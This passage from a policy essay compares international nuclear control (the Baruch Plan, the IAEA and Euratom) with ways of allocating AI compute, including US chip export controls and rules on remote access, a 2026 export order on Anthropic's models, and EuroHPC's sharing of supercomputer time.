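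Whether inspection or disarmament came first, one side would have been exposed. If inspection came first, the Soviet Union would reveal its industrial sites while the United States still had bombs to drop on them, and it could not make that knowledge secret again if the deal collapsed. If disarmament came first, the United States would give up its main weapon before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building one. Barnard and colleagues had required that the United States remain relatively secure if the plan failed, and Soviet officials could read this condition because the United States had published the report.

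In June 1947 the Soviet Union offered periodic inspection of mines and plants, and special investigations of suspected violations, but still insisted that the ban on atomic weapons take effect before the controls. The majority rejected the offer by nine votes to two in April 1948. Their statement, which Goldschmidt helped to write, called it completely unrealistic to expect a nation to renounce atomic weapons without assurance that all others would be prevented from making them. Goldschmidt later noted the irony that 127 countries had done so by 1986. He wondered whether the West had missed a chance, though he doubted that anyone could have finished a treaty before the first Soviet test in 1949. Later in 1948 the Soviet Union proposed that the ban and the controls start together, but the problem remained, because a country can dismantle a few dozen bombs much faster than the world can build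 an inspectorate.

Each side blamed the other. According to a chronology hosted by ICAAD, a human rights organisation, a 1949 report concluded that the majority powers put world security above sovereignty, while the Soviet Union put sovereignty first. The official Soviet account is that the authority would have put other countries' nuclear production under American control and gathered military intelligence for Washington. That fear had some basis, since ten of the Commission's twelve members were on the American side. But Soviet archive documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* indicate that Stalin and his foreign minister did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable, and the first Soviet reactor had started up six days before the vote.

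The veto probably mattered less than the people arguing about it claimed. A great power could have used force to resist punishment under any voting rule, so abolishing the veto would have given the authority a legal right to punish without the strength to do it.

### How the IAEA works

In December 1953, President Eisenhower revived the idea of an international agency in a more modest form. States would contribute nuclear material to a common pool for peaceful use. The United States told the Soviet Union the following year that the proposal was not a measure for controlling weapons. The Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 1956), its founding treaty, dates from October 1956 and took effect in July 1957. It requires the agency to promote atomic energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance does not serve a military purpose.

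A Board of Governors from 35 states runs the agency between annual conferences of all its members. Some seats go to the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the conference elects the others, taking region into account. Each governor has one vote, and no state has a veto. Under the voting rules printed in East Germany's official gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), a simple majority decides most questions, and the budget needs a two-thirds majority.

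The IAEA's right to inspect comes from a safeguards agreement with each state. The state keeps accounts of its nuclear material and reports them. Inspectors compare the accounts with the plant's records, weigh and sample material, and install seals and cameras. For each part of a plant they calculate the material unaccounted for:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

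If a plant starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 300, ships 280 and ends with 518, 2 kilograms are missing. The gap may be a measurement error or a theft. The agency uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as the approximate amount from which a state could make a bomb. A large reprocessing plant may handle 8,000 kilograms a year, so a measurement error of 1 per cent would be 80 kilograms, ten times the agency's figure for a bomb. Inspectors reduce the problem by closing the accounts more often and watching the material with cameras, but accounting alone could not rule out a diversion at such a plant.

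If the Board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it reports the case to the Security Council. The agency can withdraw its own assistance, ask for material back and suspend a member's privileges, but it cannot fine a government or shut a plant. The Council decides whether to go further, and its permanent members still hold the veto that Baruch wanted to remove. The Board reported Iran in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. In 2011 the Board reported Syria over a suspected reactor that Israel had bombed four years earlier. Russia and China voted against the referral, and the Council took no action.

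The agency never became the world's supplier of nuclear material. The Statute allows it to receive, store and distribute material, and to act as an intermediary between members (FCDO, 1958). At the start the United States offered 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20. Japan used the agency to obtain 3 tonnes of Canadian uranium for a research reactor, but most buyers went directly to suppliers. Uranium proved more plentiful than people had feared, and supplier governments preferred to set their own conditions and win the diplomatic credit.

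A small part of the idea returned in 2019, when the IAEA received 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at a store in Kazakhstan, roughly enough for one full core of a large power reactor. A country with its safeguards in order can apply to buy from the store if politics interrupts its normal supply. The store is only a backup and gives the IAEA no control over who normally gets fuel. An AI agency that hoped to win members by sharing out chips would face the same difficulty, because countries with chips to offer could gain more influence by giving them away directly.

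### The non-proliferation bargain and the failure in Iraq

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 gave most of the world a reason to accept inspection. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which had tested a bomb before 1967. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. In return, they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear-weapon states promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty avoided the old quarrel over whether inspection or disarmament should come first by inspecting the countries without bombs and setting no date for the nuclear-weapon states to disarm.

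That inequality has been a grievance ever since, and the treaty also has gaps. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. A member may leave on three months' notice. North Korea announced its departure in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Still, far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than many governments expected in the 1960s. The treaty, American security guarantees and the cost of a weapons programme all contributed to this, though nobody can say exactly how much each did.

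Iraq showed the weakness of inspecting only what a government declares. It belonged to the treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers from the Security Council found a large secret weapons programme, some of it in other buildings at Tuwaitha. One of its enrichment methods used electromagnets, as the United States had in the Second World War. Barnard and colleagues had warned that inspectors would miss methods they had never heard of, but in Iraq they missed one that specialists knew and considered obsolete.

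The accounts had not revealed the programme, because it mostly used material and equipment that Iraq had never declared. In 1997, six years after the discovery, the IAEA's Board approved an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information, access to more places and the right to take environmental samples. It binds only states that agree to it.

### Euratom and the ownership of fissile material

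The founders of Euratom expected uranium to be scarce and wanted every user in the six member countries to have fair access to it. Under Article 86 of the treaty, special fissile materials, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, are the property of the Community wherever they are subject to its safeguards. This common ownership does not extend to natural uranium. It also excludes France's weapons material, because material for defence needs is outside the safeguards.

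The Euratom Supply Agency also has a right of option, which lets it buy ores and nuclear materials produced in the Community before anyone else. It has the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts for material from inside or outside the Community. Users tell the agency what they need, and producers tell it what they can offer. If supply falls short, the agency must share it in proportion to the orders. The European Commission supervises the agency and can veto its decisions.

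On paper, this comes closer than any other nuclear arrangement to what a world allocator of compute would do. If three companies order 600, 300 and 100 tonnes and only 500 are available, they receive 300, 150 and 50, in proportion to their orders. But a buyer can easily exploit this rule by ordering more than it needs. If the largest buyer doubles its order to 1,200 tonnes, its share rises to 375, and the others fall to about 94 and 31. An agency that rationed chips this way would have to check whether each applicant needed what it asked for.

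The expected shortage never came, and practice soon moved away from the treaty text. From 1960 the agency let users negotiate directly with suppliers and bring it the contract to sign. The Community's ownership of the material is also limited, because whoever properly holds it has an unlimited right to use and consume it and takes any gain or loss in its value. When Britain left Euratom, the Community's title to the material there passed to those who already had the right to use it.

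The powers still have some force. France dealt in nuclear material without the agency in the 1960s and argued that the supply rules had lapsed, but the European Court of Justice ruled in 1971 that they remained in force. In the 1990s the agency tried to limit Europe's dependence on cheap uranium from the former Soviet Union. It would approve one German power company's contract only if none of the uranium came from there, and the European courts upheld the condition. The Commission can also act directly against companies, a power the IAEA lacks. In 1990 it put a German fuel manufacturer under outside administration for four months for breaking the safeguards rules.

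| | Baruch's authority (proposed) | IAEA | Euratom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What may it decide? | Who runs dangerous plants and who gets a licence | Whether a state has kept its safeguards agreement | Whether a supply contract goes ahead |
| Who gave it that power? | A treaty that never came about | The Statute and an agreement with each state | A treaty that binds states and companies |
| How would it know of a breach? | Any dangerous plant outside its control would be a breach | Accounts, inspections and, in many states, wider access | Company accounts and its own inspectors |
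| What can it do about one? | Trigger punishment without a veto | Report to the Security Council | Withdraw material or put a company under administration |
| Who stays outside? | Nobody, if it was to work | Non-members, and the weapons programmes of nuclear powers | Non-member states and defence material |

Euratom shows that states will let a common body overrule them on nuclear supply, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The six founders were neighbours, shared a court and were building a common market at the same time. They also gave Euratom ownership of fissile material before private companies held much of it.

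### Chips compared with fissile material

Belfield bases the analogy partly on supply. The dual-use nuclear goods under international export rules each have 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three companies. By that measure, chips should be easier to control. But chip supply is limited by skill rather than by a mineral, as nuclear supply is. Silicon is as common as the clay and iron that the consultants of 1946 were glad to rule out. A country shut out of the market can eventually learn to make its own chips, so control over supply lasts only as long as the suppliers' lead.

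Chips are easier to count than plutonium, which a plant handles as powder and liquid and measures with some error, but an inspector learns less from the count. A shortfall of 8 kilograms of plutonium may mean a bomb, but even when every chip is accounted for, the operator could have spent the past month using them for weather forecasts or for a prohibited training run. In that respect chips are more like enrichment machines than uranium. Plutonium-239 also has a half-life of about 24,000 years, while developers of advanced AI replace their chips within a few years, so an allocation would need renewing with each generation of chips.

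The analogy is weakest for a finished model. A thief can copy a model's weights, the internal values that training adjusts, without removing anything, so the IAEA's formula would show nothing missing. Weights are closer to what Baruch called know-how. The Acheson committee wanted to release technical knowledge in stages, because no treaty could take it back. An AI agency would similarly have to act before or during training, or make sure developers guarded the weights as secrets. Once a capable model is public, control over chips can limit how many copies run at once, but not who has them.

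Private ownership makes Baruch's design much harder to repeat. In 1946 Congress made the federal government the owner of all fissile material in the United States, and private companies could not own it until 1964, so Baruch was offering government property. Most of the advanced AI chips belong to companies with shareholders, lenders and contracts to supply computing power. A world authority would have to buy the chips or persuade governments to seize them. Formal ownership like Euratom's would cost less, but it leaves holders free to use the material, so it wouldn't decide who gets compute. The agency's power over contracts is a better model because it takes effect before the goods change hands.

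Civilian demand is also far broader for AI chips than for reactor fuel. The buyers of reactor fuel are mainly the operators of some 400 power reactors, and an agency can know all of them. Banks, hospitals, universities and film studios all use AI chips. Baruch planned to reserve dangerous activities for the authority and license the others, and the nearest equivalent for AI would be to supervise only very large clusters or training runs. He warned that the line between dangerous and other activities was not fixed and would need constant re-examination.

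For AI the line would move much faster. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends mainly on physics, but the compute needed for a dangerous model depends on algorithms, which keep improving. Suppose a capability takes 10^26 operations today and developers halve that requirement every year. After five years it would take about 3 × 10^24, and a threshold fixed at 10^26 would be 32 times too high. The halving rate is only an illustration. Belfield accepts, though, that large algorithmic improvements, or advances in training across many sites, would weaken the case for these institutions. The IAEA took six years to change its rules after Iraq, and an AI agency that slow would be enforcing a threshold that no longer had much to do with the danger.

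Governments would probably also quarrel again over whether inspections or limits should come first. A government that opened its data centres to foreign inspectors before its rivals limited training would risk exposing trade secrets and model weights, while one that limited training first would have to trust its rivals until the inspectors arrived. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, and its plan required it to give up that monopoly. Now, however, the United States and China both have advanced models and large data centres, so they could open comparable sites and accept comparable limits at the same time.

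## United States chip controls as a worldwide system of allocation

The United States already decides who may buy advanced AI chips in much of the world. It does this under its own export law, and other countries have no vote. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and grants the licences. In January 2025 it set quotas of computing power for well over a hundred countries. It never enforced them, but they are probably the most detailed plan any government has published for dividing AI chips among nations.

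### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

Export laws normally cover goods that leave the country that passed them, but TSMC makes most advanced AI chips in Taiwan. American export law still covers these chips through the foreign direct product rule. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the 2025 regulations, a chip made abroad falls under American export law if it is the direct product of listed American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose major equipment is such a product. Chip designers and factories depend so heavily on American software and machines that practically every advanced AI chip is covered. A Brazilian company may therefore need a licence from Washington for a chip that goes straight from Taiwan to São Paulo.

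The bureau decides which chips count as advanced mainly by their total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The strictest controls start at a TPP of 4,800. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800.

The controls began in October 2022 and were meant to keep even small numbers of these chips from the Chinese military and intelligence services. The bureau extended them to more countries a year later. The Netherlands and Japan, which make essential chipmaking machines, introduced their own controls on those machines in 2023 after American pressure. Until 2025, the American controls aimed to deny chips to particular countries. The 2025 rule also covered large numbers of chips going to countries that the United States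 had no quarrel with.

### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the country.

| Group | Examples | Advanced chips | Unpublished weights of the most advanced models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
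| The United States and 18 partners | Japan, Taiwan, Britain, Germany | Generally no licence, once the buyer had certified how it would use them | No licence for most transfers |
| Most other countries | India, Brazil, Poland, Israel | Small orders without a licence, larger ones up to a national quota, more for trusted buyers | Usually refused, except to companies based in the first group |
| Countries under an American arms embargo, and Macau | China, Russia, Iran | Usually refused | Usually refused |

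A company's nationality mattered as well as its address. Nationality depended on where the ultimate parent company had its headquarters, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Paris counted as Chinese. The Bureau of Industry and Security pointed to reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips.

To join the first group, a country needed safeguards against diversion (passing chips on to forbidden users) and an economy likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. Ten of the European Union's 27 members qualified. A company could truck a server freely from Berlin to Warsaw under European law, but American law put Germany and Poland in different groups.

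The bureau also proposed a new control, shown in the last column of the table, on the weights of any unpublished model trained with at least 10^26 operations. It exempted published weights and unpublished models less capable than the best published one, because an adversary would have no reason to steal those. It placed no new restrictions on using a model through an app or over the internet. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) described the whole scheme as an attempt to set the export and security terms for the AI market.

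### What 790 million units would have bought

Each country in the middle group had a quota of 790,000,000 TPP for the three years from 2025 to 2027. Dividing by the H100's rating converts this into chips:

*790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s*

Perkins Coie, an American law firm, also put the quota at roughly 50,000 high-end chips. A government that gave Washington suitable security assurances could double its quota. Newer chips would have used up the quota faster because it was set by total performance. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the quota of 790 million TPP would cover about 22,000 of them.

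Every country in the group got the same amount, whatever its size. India would have had one H100 for every 29,000 people, and Malta one for every 11. Unlike Euratom's proportional rule, a flat quota gives buyers no reason to order too much, but it is not based on need.

The quota was large enough to train a model with 10^26 operations, the rule's own threshold for controlling weights. A single cluster of 50,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed would reach that threshold in about two months. But the bureau expected the leading developers to be using far larger clusters by 2027, and it intended the quota to keep other countries behind them.

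A company could avoid the national quota by becoming a "validated end user", or trusted buyer. The bureau examined an applicant's security, ownership and dealings with the governments and armed forces of embargoed countries. A validated company based in the first group could build data centres almost anywhere under a single authorisation, but it had to keep at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power within that group and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. If it owned a million H100s, it could place up to 500,000 abroad, including up to 250,000 in the middle group, of which no more than 70,000 could be in India.

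Trusted buyers from the middle group had separate limits in each country, which rose every quarter until the start of 2027.

| Limit | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small orders by one buyer in a year, without a licence | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| One country's quota, 2025–27 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
| The same quota with government assurances | 1,580,000,000 | 100,000 |
| One trusted company in one country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
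| One trusted company in one country, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

By 2027 a single trusted company could have held more than six times the ordinary quota of its host country, and its chips would not have counted against that quota. This suggests the quota was mostly a means of pressure, and the bureau said it hoped the limits would push buyers to accept its security conditions. Even the trusted companies were to stay about a year behind the cluster size that the most advanced models would need.

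Companies were to start complying with the AI diffusion rule on 15 May 2025. That month the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and told its enforcement officers to ignore it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The law firm's later alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), mentions protests from the chip industry and American allies. The formal repeal took another 18 months.

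### Licences for China

After dropping quotas for friendly countries, the United States began to license chip sales to China. President Trump announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 and more memory. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began to review such sales case by case, instead of usually refusing them, if the chips had a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, independent testers in the United States had to check the chips, and the government collected a 25 per cent tariff when the chips entered the country on their way to China.

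By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each. None had received any by then, and Chinese firms had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026), citing anonymous sources. Each company's allowance was one and a half times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed for all of India.

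How many chips eventually moved is uncertain. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales to China of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Financial Express, citing Reuters, reports that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 sat in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter mainland China. Nvidia's sales figure cannot cover all 600,000, since that would imply a price of $4,000 a chip, a small fraction of what an H200 costs. Unless the estimate is wrong, most of them must belong to other quarters or to sales that Nvidia had not yet counted.

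On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China. The company gave no reason, according to the Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Beijing restricts imports of the H200 because it wants Chinese companies to use Chinese processors, so a buyer needed approval from both the American and Chinese governments, which had opposite aims.

### Renting chips across a border

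A company that cannot import chips can rent them in another country. The location of data centres therefore matters, because a government can inspect them or cut off their power only within its own territory.

Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, mapped where the largest public cloud companies keep their AI chips. They recorded which kinds of AI chips, if any, the companies offered in each cloud region, a group of data centres that customers can choose, and sorted countries into three classes. The "Compute North" hosts chips powerful enough to be useful for training advanced models. The "Compute South" hosts chips better suited to running finished models, and "compute deserts" host no public cloud AI chips. In June 2025 the *New York Times*, using data from the same Oxford researchers, counted only 32 countries with data centres specialised for AI.

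Cloud companies don't publish how many chips each region contains, so on the map a region with a few hundred looks the same as one with a hundred thousand. The 2024 study also leaves out companies' private clusters and public supercomputers, such as those that European states share through the EuroHPC programme. Still, it shows that most governments would have little AI hardware within reach if they tried to use hardware to regulate training.

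Chip rental also weakens American control. If a Chinese company rents H100s in a Malaysian data centre, the chips stay in Malaysia and the company receives only the results. The bureau had long advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this guidance and explains how a new rule departs from it.

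The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to avoid the existing restrictions. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies from China or other embargoed countries access to more than 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the requirement can also apply to chips already installed abroad if the data centre later starts serving such customers. Centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

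The control depends on customer checks. An exporter must keep records of how the data centre identifies its customers and who ultimately owns them, and must treat a refusal to supply this information as a warning sign. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) had argued for giving cloud companies this sort of role. It says they can help a regulator by protecting valuable models from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers are doing, and enforcing rules. Cloud access is also easier to adjust than a shipment, because a provider can suspend a customer and later restore the service, while an exporter can't easily recall a chip.

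A customer could still stay under the limit by dividing its work among data centres. If a Chinese company rented 750 H100s in each of ten centres with different owners, it would have 7,500 chips without taking any one centre over the limit, provided the centres had no other such customers. The rule adds together centres that share workloads over a network, as they would have to for a single large training run. Ten separate jobs, or a finished model answering questions from ten centres, would be much harder to catch.

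The same rule formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, but kept the worldwide reach of American law over foreign-made chips. It also introduced licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, where some approved buyers are exempt. Without fixed quotas, buyers in these countries now depend on how officials judge each application.

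It is unclear whether the bureau has the legal power to do this. WilmerHale points out that the rule appears to regulate a service that foreigners provide to other foreigners, and that the bureau had supported a bill in Congress to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought existing law fell short. If a court also found that existing law fell short, cloud rental could again be outside the controls.

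### From chips to models

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to cut off access to two finished models. Anthropic stated that it had received an order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) quotes the statement and reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department's letter. Reuters obtained the letter, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 12 June. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) relays the Reuters report that the stated concern was that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models.

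Anthropic switched both models off for all customers that night, including Americans, saying it did so to ensure compliance. A company that sells online usually knows a customer's payment details but not their citizenship, which is probably why Anthropic didn't exclude only foreigners.

American export law has long treated showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export. Fortune (2026) reports that the June order therefore covered Anthropic staff who were not citizens. The Diffusion Rule was written to avoid this problem by exempting people who worked for companies based in the United States or a partner country. It also did not restrict access over the internet. The June order went further on both points, and it was issued as a letter to one company, without a published rule or a comment period.

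Lutnick withdrew the requirement in a second letter, dated 30 June. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter as ending the licence requirement for both exports and deemed exports. The ban had lasted 18 days. During that time, a hospital in Toronto or a bank in Tokyo could have lost a tool it relied on because of a decision made without its own government or any international body. This kind of control works only while the developer keeps the weights private and runs the model on its own or rented servers.

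### Should one state do the allocating?

The clearest advantage is speed. The bureau released its November rule three days before it took effect, and Anthropic obeyed the June order within hours. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international forum for coordinating export controls on sensitive technology, decides by consensus and includes Russia, so it would have had difficulty agreeing on either measure.

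Washington can also enforce its decisions against companies that have never operated in America, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has no comparable power. A data centre operator that breaks the rules may be unable to buy the next generation of chips, which it will want within a few years. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department also threatened import restrictions and trade blacklisting where countries tolerate evasion.

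The speed at which the United States can change its rules also makes the system unstable for everyone else. Between January 2025 and November 2026 it announced worldwide chip quotas, abandoned them, opened sales to China and then restricted rentals in third countries. A government planning a national data centre, which may take three years to build, would have had to rethink its supply several times. A slower international body would at least give buyers rules they could plan around.

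The people affected have no vote on these decisions. Foreign companies and governments may send comments, though in November the comment period began only once the rule was in force. Holland & Knight points out that Israeli chip designers will face immediate disruption unless they already have approval, even though Israel is a close American ally. Protest can work, as it seems to have against the Diffusion Rule, but it works best for allies and large companies. American law also requires the bureau to protect the country's technological lead. The bureau cited global development as a reason to let chips spread, but when a poorer country's needs conflict with the American lead, the law puts the lead first.

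Critics also argue that refusing chips to a country encourages it to make its own. Nvidia held about 95 per cent of China's advanced chip market before the controls tightened. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that Chinese firms intensified work on their own AI chips after 2022, that Huawei made significant progress, and that American officials came to see limited H200 sales as a way to slow this work. China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, so the controls probably accelerated the effort more than they caused it. Beijing's reluctance to admit the H200s suggests that reopening sales does not easily reverse the effort, and each advance in Chinese chipmaking reduces Washington's control over chip allocation.

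Smuggling is harder to assess because nobody has a reliable count of the chips that reach forbidden buyers. The bureau considered the risk of diversion high enough to require licences for five more countries. Chips are small and valuable, and an exporter in California cannot easily check whether a server is still in the building in Johor where the buyer said it would be. Some engineers propose chips that transmit their location.

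Like the United States, a world body would face smugglers and would need local officials to visit buildings and check customs records. States that had helped write the rules might be more willing to do that work. In November Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, information that American officials would otherwise struggle to get. Days later the United States placed Malaysia under its new licence requirement.

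## EuroHPC: a European body that allots computing time

The American controls govern who may buy chips. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), based in Luxembourg, buys supercomputers together with its member states and allocates time on them. It is the nearest working model for a body that would allot compute among countries.

### Members, votes and money

The EU founded EuroHPC in 2018. *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021) gave it its present form and lets it run until the end of 2033. The regulation lists the EU (represented by the European Commission), all 27 EU countries, Iceland and Norway as members. Other countries with ties to EU research programmes can join, as Britain did in 2024. Industry associations can be members too, but they have no vote.

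The Commission holds half of the votes on the Governing Board, so nothing passes without it. How the other half is weighted depends on the decision. When the board sets the conditions for access, each country has an equal vote and at least half of them must agree. When it chooses where a machine will go, only EU countries vote, and the majority must include 55 per cent of them and 65 per cent of their population. When it approves the purchase of a particular machine, votes are proportional to financial contributions, and a decision needs 75 per cent of the total vote.

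Suppose two countries pay 60 and 40 per cent of the national share of a machine, which gives them 30 and 20 per cent of all the votes. The Commission and the larger payer together hold 80 per cent, while the Commission and the smaller payer hold only 70. Of the two countries, therefore, only the larger payer can block a purchase.

EuroHPC is supranational in the narrow sense that a country can lose a vote on where a machine goes. But no country has to host one, and those that volunteer must commit in advance to pay their share. For the largest machines, the EU pays up to half of the purchase and running costs, and the host country or group of countries pays the rest. For mid-range machines, the EU's limit is 35 per cent. A country that already hosts a machine of either kind must normally wait five years before bidding for another.

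### From application to computing time

Suppose a university group in Ljubljana wants to train a model that forecasts floods. It first picks a call for applications. EuroHPC runs small calls for testing code, regular calls for ordinary projects and extreme-scale calls for projects that need a large part of a machine. The group qualifies because it works in an EU country, and as a public body it pays nothing.

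Engineers at the centre that runs the machine then check that the group's code works on it and can keep many chips busy at once. Outside scientists judge the project's merit, and a panel ranks it against the others, since there are rarely enough hours for everyone. A successful group typically gets access for a year. In return, it must share its results under open-science rules and report on its work.

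Companies have a quicker route to computing time because a 2024 amendment allowed EuroHPC to create a separate access mode for AI start-ups (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024). A small firm can request up to 5,000 chip-hours to try out a machine or up to 50,000 for a project, and larger requests go through a fuller review. A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour, so 50,000 would run about 70 chips for a month. Small firms working on their own products don't have to follow the open-science rules, so they can keep a model secret.

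Each centre must send the Governing Board a yearly audit of how its users spent their computing time. The audit would expose a centre that gave the EU less time than it owed, but it reveals little about what a model trained on the machine can do. Disputes with a centre can go to the EU's Court of Justice, and the Commission can suspend EU funding if other members don't pay what they promised.

### Splitting the time on JUPITER

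JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in western Germany, is the most powerful EuroHPC machine. Its budget is 500 million euros. EuroHPC pays half, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia pay a quarter each. Under the 2021 rules, the EU's share of the time matches its share of the cost, and the host gets the remainder. JUPITER has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, so a full year of operation comes to:

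*24,000 chips × 8,760 hours ≈ 210 million chip-hours*

About 105 million of these go to the EU, for applicants from all over Europe, and 105 million to Germany, which allots them through its own procedures. Maintenance reduces the actual totals somewhat.

Each of JUPITER's chips is about as fast as an H100, so the machine has just under half the computing power of the 50,000 H100s that the American Diffusion Rule would have allowed Poland. A training run of 10^26 operations, at 40 per cent of peak speed, would occupy the whole machine for about four months and use two thirds of the EU's share of its hours for the year.

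EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) puts JUPITER fifth in the world in November 2026. But the ranking includes only machines that their owners submit, and most private AI clusters don't appear in it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, named xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operational AI data centre in September 2026, with a capacity of about 946 megawatts. JUPITER drew about 16 megawatts in a ranking test, roughly one-sixtieth of that capacity.

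### AI Factories and Gigafactories

The 2024 amendment also created the AI Factories, supercomputing centres with AI chips and staff who help companies use them. There are 19, in 16 EU countries. Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026), citing EuroHPC's July count, also lists 13 smaller branches that give small firms and start-ups free advice.

Some of the earliest large awards went to companies that build language models. In 2024 four firms, from Belgium, France, Latvia and Spain, won an EU competition and shared 8 million chip-hours. The Latvian firm, Tilde, used its 2 million on the Finnish machine LUMI to train an open model that handles smaller European languages better than most models do.

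The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) states that even the most advanced AI Factories will be able to develop "mainly middle-range AI models". It therefore allows EuroHPC to support AI Gigafactories, which are several times larger. The Council of the European Union's record of the vote (2026) shows that every government approved the regulation. According to the European Parliament's *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)* (2025), Parliament had wanted to define a gigafactory as a site with more than 100,000 advanced AI processors. The final text gives no number.

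EuroHPC opened bidding for the AI gigafactories on 30 July 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports that 18 EU countries have signed up to buy computing time jointly with EuroHPC from up to seven sites. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* gives the required sizes as multiples of Europe's most powerful AI Factory. The chip numbers below rest on the assumption that this factory is JUPITER.

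| | Up to four medium sites | Up to three large sites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips per site, phase one | 24,000 | about 48,000 |
| Chips per site, phase two | 72,000 | at least 96,000 |
| EU money per site, phase one | up to €100 million | up to €200 million |
| EU money per site, phase two | up to a further €400 million | up to a further €800 million |

If all seven sites reached full size, they would have at least 576,000 chips. If each chip drew as much power as an H100, the sites would need about 730 megawatts before cooling, less than Colossus 2 alone. Newer chips each draw more power but also do more work.

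The EU would contribute 5 billion euros, and the participating countries would match it. The Commission hopes this will attract at least 20 billion in private money. But Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, reports that only about 1 billion euros is committed, which equals the EU's total for phase one. According to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, the remaining 4 billion depends on an EU budget for 2028 to 2034 that governments haven't agreed on.

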